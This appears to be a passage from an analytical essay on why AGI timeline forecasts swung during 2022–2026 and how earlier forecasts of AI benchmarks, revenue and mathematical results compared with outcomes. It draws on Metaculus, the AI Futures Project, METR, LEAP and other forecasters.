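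The same effect makes the 2026 shortening larger than it looks. Another year without an announcement would, on its own, have moved the median from June 2033 to about mid-2034, but it moved to April 2030 instead.

### Why no path of dates is irrational in itself

We can say how much movement is too much for a probability because it always lies between 0 and 1. A date has no such limits, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that we can't say how much is too much for a series of expected values, such as an average forecast date. For any such series, however wild, some flow of evidence would make it very likely. For example, an expected value that goes from 0.01 to 0.99 and back many times is very strange if the only possible outcomes are 0 and 1, but it can be quite ordinary if outcomes range from −1,000 to 1,000.

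Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure that general AI will arrive in 2040 and gives a 1% chance to the year 5040, in case the problem is far harder than it looks. Her average date is 2070. If new evidence leads her to halve the 1%, her average falls to 2055, so shifting half a percentage point of probability moves her timeline by 15 years.

Such remote possibilities have little effect on a median, but it can jump for another reason. Many people think that current methods will either produce general AI fairly soon or stop making progress, in which case general AI will take decades. Someone who puts a 49% chance on general AI arriving by 2032 and the rest on dates after 2060 has a median after 2060. Raising the 49% to 51% brings the median forward by about thirty years.

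Augenblick and Rabin also show how to judge the size of a jump. The expected squared movement of a forecast's mean equals the expected fall in its variance, so judging a jump requires the forecaster's whole distribution. The forecaster who allows for the year 5040 has a standard deviation of almost 300 years, so a change of 15 years is small for her. The simplest alternative is to choose one date, such as the end of 2030, and track the probability the forecast gives to the event happening by then.

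### Who moves the median?

A community forecast can also jump because different people are making it. In April 2022, commenters on Leong's post pointed out that the number of forecasters on the weaker question had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. One asked whether earlier forecasters had changed their minds or newcomers with shorter timelines had joined. Under the weights Metaculus uses today, the newest 70 of 354 forecasts have about 87% of the total weight, so if the 70 newcomers forecast last, they alone would have determined the median.

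The effect is stronger now that each question has more forecasters. With 1,900 forecasters, the 58 or so with the most recent forecasts account for half the weight. A jump of several years may therefore reflect the views of about 60 people. Those who update a question that could stay open for decades are probably the ones excited by recent news.

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discussed two explanations for the April 2022 fall. The first was three recent advances: the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a paper showing that developers had been training their models inefficiently. Alexander doubted that they mattered more than four or five earlier advances from the past decade, yet the crowd had halved its expected wait. The second explanation was an information cascade, which worried Alexander because many Metaculus users who forecast AI read LessWrong,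 where the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had just published a very pessimistic essay.

The median fell another four years by June and reached 2027 by December. If panic had caused the earlier fall, the median should have drifted back as the panic passed, so the continued fall is some evidence against that explanation. However, further AI advances in the same months could have hidden a reversal.

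### Three updates from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has explained its forecast changes in more detail than a crowd can. It published updates in April, August and November 2026.

The April and August updates mainly concerned the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By November, the headline milestone had become the Superhuman AI Researcher, which arrives roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if it could hire the best humans in the world.

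| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the April change. Most concerned the time horizon, a measure from the independent evaluator METR of how long a software task an AI can complete at a given success rate, in hours of work for a human expert. METR had revised the measure, and the time horizon had kept growing fast with new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also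 been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one.

Small changes in such inputs can move a date by years. Suppose the time horizon is 1.5 hours, as it was in April 2026 at an 80% success rate, and grows at a steady rate. Counting 2,000 working hours to a year, reaching three years of work takes about 12 doublings, or five and a half years at 5.5 months each. Reaching one year of work takes about 10.4 doublings, or three and a half years at 4 months each. The actual model allows for faster growth, so its dates are earlier, but it depends on the same inputs.

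In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI. In the simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo puts the present uplift at 2, assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and expects an Automated Coder when uplift reaches 20. That requires 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

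Their timelines became only slightly shorter. All three methods gave similar dates. The forecasters found this somewhat encouraging, but the methods feed into the same model, so some agreement was likely. The gap between each forecaster's 10th and 90th percentiles was much larger than any change in the medians. Kokotajlo's range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

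The November update had a larger cause, an eleven-week METR study of how fast Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, was improving its models. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

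Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. This follows from METR's two estimates, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 is 1.72. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November at less than 4%. All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

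The headline dates alone are a misleading measure of this change because they refer to different milestones. Kokotajlo's date went from November 2027 to 2027, but the first was for the easier milestone. His forecast for the harder one moved from about the end of 2028 to some time in 2027. Lifland's must have moved more, because in August he didn't expect even the easier milestone, the Automated Coder, until 2030, and in November he expected the harder one in 2027.

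### How surprising was the METR report?

A model is open to doubt when an outcome occurs that it gave less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues do doubt theirs, and they list several hypotheses about where it went wrong without reaching firm conclusions. But that probability was for the true speed-up, which METR only estimated. An estimate as high as 1.7 was more likely than that, because an estimate can be higher than the true value.

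METR's result also depends on its assumptions. When it judged the difficulty of the test questions in other ways, it found that progress was 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as before. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.1 to 2.5 times as fast. The lowest figure is largely consistent with the August model. The 80% is a guess, the study covers one company, and the public version leaves out key evidence that growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration.

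Besides the report, Lifland and colleagues used other methods, which gave a wide range of dates. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line pointed to July or September 2027. Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up pointed to mid-2028. The project's full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027.

Many people shortened their AI timelines after reading the same document, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expected superintelligence by 2030, among those who had updated, but there were also many sceptics. If ten forecasters update because of the same report, their agreement does not provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

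The Metaculus crowd reacted much less. Its median for the stricter question was 8 November 2030 by late October, and by December it had moved only seven months earlier, to April 2030. The probability of a general AI system by April 2030 had therefore risen from about 46% to 50%. The two forecasts also measure different things, because the AI Futures Project assumes that companies go as fast as they technically can, while the Metaculus date has to allow for wars, regulation and deliberate delays.

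### Should forecasters have seen the changes coming?

Joe Carlsmith argued in 2023 that many people's worry about AI rises predictably. They already believe in the abstract that AI will become very capable, but each impressive system still surprises them. Anyone who can foresee becoming more worried, he argued, should be more worried now. He was writing about the danger from AI, but the argument applies equally to timelines. If you expect the next few models to shorten your timeline and can't imagine anything that would lengthen it, your timeline is already too long.

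Some forecasters do describe themselves this way. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked the published forecasts of 15 people and groups between 2023 and April 2026. Its author admits to having a fair idea of which way the next update will go.

The strongest reply is that forecasters were responding to new evidence. A commenter on Leong's 2023 post argued that, until people could use models like GPT-4 themselves, news about them sounded like the hype around IBM's Watson, which had disappointed. Forecasters who were unsure whether the claims were true were right to change their forecasts only after they found out.

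Deciding between these views depends on whether the updates kept going in the same direction. FutureSearch found that most forecasters moved to earlier dates between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, only Benjamin Todd moved earlier, while Kokotajlo, Lifland, the Metaculus crowd and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all moved later. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier again.

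Unlike a community median, this method follows the same people, which rules out a change in who is forecasting. But FutureSearch included people with somewhat different definitions of general AI, and rounded their forecasts to four dates. The forecasters also responded to the same news, so the tracker records about three shared surprises, not dozens of separate ones. These alternated in direction, which is not the pattern that predictable updating would produce.

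Attempts to extrapolate the trend also failed. In March 2023, another commenter on Leong's post fitted a line to the stricter question's median and found that the forecast date was moving 5.5 years earlier each year. At that rate, it would have reached the present in October 2025. A line fitted only to the forecasts since 2022 reached the present on 31 October 2023. Someone who followed Carlsmith's advice by jumping to the end of either line would have been badly wrong. A different reader of the same chart saw one steep fall in early 2022 and little trend after it.

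Predicting that a volatile median will swing is easier than predicting which way. Someone who says the median will shift earlier by five years at some point in the next three years may well be right, but it may be just as likely to shift later by five years in that time.

The weaker question's median has moved more than twenty years earlier over the whole record, but this does not confirm that the early crowd was slow. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, a median of 2050 in early 2020 implies a 17% chance of arrival by early 2028. Even if weakly general AI arrives by then, the early crowd will have given about a one-in-six chance to something that happened, on a question that had only about 20 forecasters at the start.

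The November 2026 update gives Carlsmith's argument the least support. Kokotajlo had published probabilities from a detailed model and already had shorter timelines than most. If METR's estimate is right, he was surprised by an outcome to which his own model had given a very low probability.

### The same word for different milestones

People call many different milestones "AGI", and the choice of definition can affect a forecast more than years of news. The median Metaculus forecasts for weakly general and general AI were 15 years apart in April 2022 and about three years apart by October 2026.

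The wording of a question matters even within one survey. 80,000 Hours describes a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which thousands of AI researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 AI could do every task better or more cheaply than people. When asked about automating all occupations, they gave only a 20% chance by 2079, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

80,000 Hours also criticises the definition in the stricter Metaculus question as both too demanding and too lenient. It requires general robotic abilities, which an AI wouldn't need for most remote work, but it doesn't require an AI to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. Forecasters who don't read the criteria may instead forecast whatever they think AGI means, which can change as AI improves even though the question's text stays the same. The question also requires that someone has tested and publicly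 announced the system, so it could stay open after a capable system exists.

The largest gap in 2026 was between Metaculus and an expert panel. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which the median expert expected AGI in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. In the survey, AGI meant a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at almost all the work of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

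These dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, the median moves to about 2057, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (62.5% of 80% is 50%). That is 27 years after the Metaculus median, a far larger gap than any swing in either forecast during 2025 and 2026.

The institute didn't compare its AGI dates with earlier ones, so the survey doesn't show whether the panel's timeline had been stable. The institute did repeat a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, 8 of a century and 9 of a millennium. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Changes in membership can't explain these increases, since the same people answered both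 times. Still, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. The panel answered six months before METR's report, so the survey can't show how experts reacted to that report.

Different definitions account for only part of the gap. According to 80,000 Hours, a group of superforecasters in 2022 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the stricter Metaculus definition. In 2023, Samotsvety, another group of successful forecasters, gave about 28% by 2030 using the same definition. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, but Samotsvety's members had also studied AI much more closely, and people interested in AI may tend to expect AGI sooner.

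The Metaculus crowd's forecasts also contradict each other, which is a better sign of error than any of these swings. On a third question, the crowd forecasts how long it will take to get from weakly general AI to superintelligence. This should be at least as long as the wait from weakly general to general AI, since superintelligence should come no earlier than general AI. In March 2023, a commenter on Leong's post noticed that the forecast was 42.6 months, while the medians for the two kinds of AI were almost eight years apart. In October 2025 the forecast was 32.8 months and the gap between the medians was 68 months. A year later they were 28.1 and 38 months.

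The third question has only about a fifth as many forecasters, and the median forecast of a gap needn't equal the gap between two median forecasts. These differences could explain a mismatch of ten months, but are very unlikely to explain one of more than four years. At least one of the three forecasts in March 2023 was probably badly wrong, and anyone could have discovered this without waiting for AGI or the next swing.

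## Were earlier swings in AI forecasts borne out?

Swings towards faster AI progress have mostly been borne out, though they were often too small. The evidence so far goes against the 2025 shift towards longer timelines. Forecasts of when general AI will arrive cannot be scored yet because those questions are still open, but many forecasts of AI's test scores, revenue and mathematical results have come due.

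### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament about the risks facing humanity. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

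| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasters weren't too cautious about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

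Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, neither group beat a rule that extends the current trend. The median of their forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it didn't beat that rule either. A crowd that starts too low on a fast-moving benchmark will have to make large upward revisions later, however well it updates.

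### The expert panel of 2025

The institute started a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts by this panel and others with events up to October 2026. The table combines his figures with the institute's own.

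| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% around the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
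| Share of work assisted by AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The clearest miss was the forecast for FrontierMath. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030, and the median member of the public expected a score of 50%. Models passed 90% more than three years early.

The programming result is less certain. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, a reader points out that the score came from 15 problems. The best models had each solved one when the panel answered, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounted to about two problems. Todd puts the score at the end of 2025 higher, at 53%.

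Todd dates the time horizon passing three hours to April 2026, presumably when the model came out. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published the figure, 3 hours and 6 minutes, on 8 May, while the panel was still answering the question. That was already more than the public expected by the end of the year, and almost as much as the experts and superforecasters expected.

The forecast about work was too low partly because its starting point was wrong. Murphy and colleagues had told panelists that AI assisted 2% of US work hours in November 2024, but a later version of the same research put the figure at about 4.1%. The forecasters overestimated growth, however. They expected the share to double within about a year, but on the revised figures it rose by about 40%.

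Todd thinks that many of his own forecasts were too low because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last. On an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, the best score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. Todd often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. That was a sensible response to uncertainty, but it meant his forecasts on nearly every benchmark would be too low if the fast trend continued or too high if it stopped.

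Todd also has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He is on the panel, and he chose which forecasts to score. But the institute published the panel's forecasts before the outcomes, so anyone can check them. Todd also reports that his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic.

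### Famous mathematics problems

The forecasts that missed by the most years were about unsolved problems in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences answered a survey by the research group AI Impacts. According to Todd, their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven problems, only one of which had been solved at the time.

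On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In October, Todd had already counted OpenAI's solution to another, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

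A median date that turns out 28 years too late isn't necessarily a calibration failure. With a constant yearly chance, a median of 2054 implies about a 5% chance by the end of 2026. Other forecasts imply similar or lower figures:

- **The LEAP experts:** In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. With a constant yearly chance, that is about 7% by the end of 2026. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30% by 2040, and another quarter gave more than 81%.
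- **Todd:** He gave a 7% chance by December 2027.
- **Metaculus:** In November 2025, 21 forecasters had a median of December 2059 for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis by anyone, which implies about 2% within a year.

Some forecasters were less sceptical. In November 2025, 230 Metaculus users gave AI a 38% chance in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* covered more problems, and in April 2026 its traders gave a 29% chance of AI solving one before 2027.

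### Did forecasts improve after they swung?

An upward swing at the end of 2024 greatly reduced the error of one crowd forecast. The website AI Digest had asked people to predict what AI would score on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%.

*How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that the announced score was already above earlier respondents' median forecast for a year later. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts. The score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, more than 16 points above the early median. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the median of all 421 respondents on each benchmark.

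| Benchmark | Best score at first | After o3 | Median forecast | Score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |

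The FrontierMath median of 40% includes the early answers, so the median of the later answers was probably higher and may have been too high. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents' forecasts were too high. Some argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve, and expected them to level off near 90%.

Forecasts also overshot in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a Manifold market that opened after o3's result. Its 14 traders gave a 59% chance to scores above 50% and only 12% to the range that included the true score. Even so, a forecast of 50% would have been closer to the outcome than the median forecast before o3.

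The lengthening of forecasts in 2025 had the opposite effect on a question about mathematics. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when AI will settle a Millennium problem without human help, and requires the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. The last two columns give the Brier scores that the forecast of this happening before 2030 would receive if it does happen by then and if it doesn't.

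| Reading | Median date | Chance before 2030 | Forecasters | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | December 2033 | 39.3% | 14 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| August 2025 | August 2035 | 26.8% | 18 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| June 2026 | December 2035 | 26.5% | 17 | 0.54 | 0.07 |

The question is still open. Alpöge guided some of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof may not count as a system's independent work, and a journal would have to accept it. But AI systems now produce proofs of this kind, and three years remain. If one of these proofs qualifies, the forecast was clearly better before it lengthened than after.

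The crowd's mistake was smaller than its full 12.5-point fall from 39.3% to 26.8%. With a constant yearly chance of a solution, about four of those points would have disappeared between January and August because seven months had passed without one. The crowd was also so small that a few people could have moved the median, since the newest four of 18 forecasts carry about 48% of the total weight under Metaculus's system. The rest of the fall was in the wrong direction, and the crowd hadn't reversed it by June 2026.

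Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also lengthened their timelines in 2025, and they had better grounds at the time. Their scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, includes dated predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares these with events and finds that measurable progress went at roughly 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, progress that takes 12 months in the scenario would take about 18 months in reality.

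The scenario forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion four months later than forecast, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress appeared slower than forecast partly because the scenario's writers later lowered their estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research when they wrote it.

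When Lifland and colleagues repeated the exercise in August 2026, progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. By November, they calculated from METR's report that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Lengthening their timelines therefore fitted the evidence from 2025 but, if METR's estimate is right, looked like an overreaction a year later.

AI progress can be slower than *AI 2027* described and still faster than nearly everyone else expected. Todd points out that the scenario showed what its authors considered most likely, which was earlier than their median, and he still counts it among the most accurate forecasts.

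### Dates that came too early

Company leaders often erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by September 2026, and four of them had failed:

- The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, so medical schools should stop training them. The number of US radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023.
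- Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

Eliezer Yudkowsky correctly forecast, in a bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think won gold with 35 points out of 42.

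Five forecasts are too few to estimate a success rate, especially since the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones. Some of the verdicts are also debatable. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was already bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025, so some agents had arguably started work by then. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He writes that, in hindsight, someone who allowed six to 18 months for whatever they promised in six would have forecast quite well. His view is compatible with the Ledger's verdicts, because the Ledger counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a failure.

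These dates came from individuals rather than community forecasts, and the evidence on crowds shows fewer misses of this kind. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%.

### Benchmarks and work

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd agreed, and says they have been right so far. A crowd could therefore have underestimated AI progress on almost every benchmark and still been well calibrated about the economy.

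Test scores are a poor guide to usefulness partly because test tasks are tidier than real work. RE-Bench gives a model one machine-learning problem at a time with quick feedback, as Epoch AI notes, whereas real AI research involves many parallel tasks and millions of lines of code. Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers also differ. A METR study published in February 2026 found that AI made them 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, according to Lifland and colleagues, while in April Anthropic's staff reported being four times as fast on average. METR thinks its own figure is too low, because people who find AI useful were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. Anthropic's figure is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate their own speed-up.

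Revenue is the main exception. The AI Digest respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Even from the correct figure, though, the tripling that many of them assumed as the fastest growth would have given only $19.2 billion. One respondent, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

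Whether a forecast was borne out can depend heavily on the benchmark, as a dispute about AI forecasters shows. In late 2025, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. Within about a year, the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, so Cowen was right on that benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers, which the study didn't let them do. Good Judgment's business relies on superforecasters, but the Good Judgment Project did find that teams beat individuals, which supports its point about discussion.

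### How many independent tests?

The many underestimates are weaker evidence than their number implies, because most of the questions depend on the same trend. Epoch AI notes that scores on different benchmarks are closely correlated, perhaps because they reflect a single level of ability. When models improve faster than expected, they beat the forecasts on mathematics, programming and computer use at the same time.

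Suppose a crowd answers n questions, and its errors on any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The average error is then only as informative as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions would be. If ρ is 0.7, twenty questions are worth 1.4 independent ones, and no number of extra questions can raise this above 1.43. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for AI forecasts, so 0.7 is only an illustration.

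The 2022 tournament shows how much it matters whether we assume the outcomes are independent. If the four AI outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. If all four depended entirely on whether AI progressed quickly, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one. For the experts, the chance ranges from one in 500 up to 8.6%. The superforecasters' record is poor on either assumption, but bad luck is a much more plausible explanation if the chance was near 2% than if it was one in 32,000.

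Errors at different times are better evidence than many errors at once, because forecasters could have learned in between. The tournament forecasts were too low in 2022, the LEAP panel's were too low on FrontierMath in 2025, and its forecast of METR's time horizon was nearly reached within weeks in 2026. This pattern resembles economists' finding that consensus forecasts adjust slowly. But reasoning models contributed to both later misses, so these errors may amount to only two or three separate tests.

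Accuracy on benchmark forecasts is also weak evidence of who is right about AGI. Among the AI Digest respondents, those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. Forecasters can predict next year's scores correctly and still disagree about what those scores imply for when AGI will arrive.

Political and social questions depend less on the capability trend, and forecasters have done worse on them. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions mostly came true, including chatbots, written chains of reasoning and AI agents, but its predictions of a surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps mostly didn't. *AI 2027* shows the same pattern. It predicted that China would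 centralise its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. Lifland and colleagues say their largest error was in forecasting public concern about AI.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, and some of them don't depend directly on test scores, such as labour-force participation in rich countries and the share of US GDP from software and information services.
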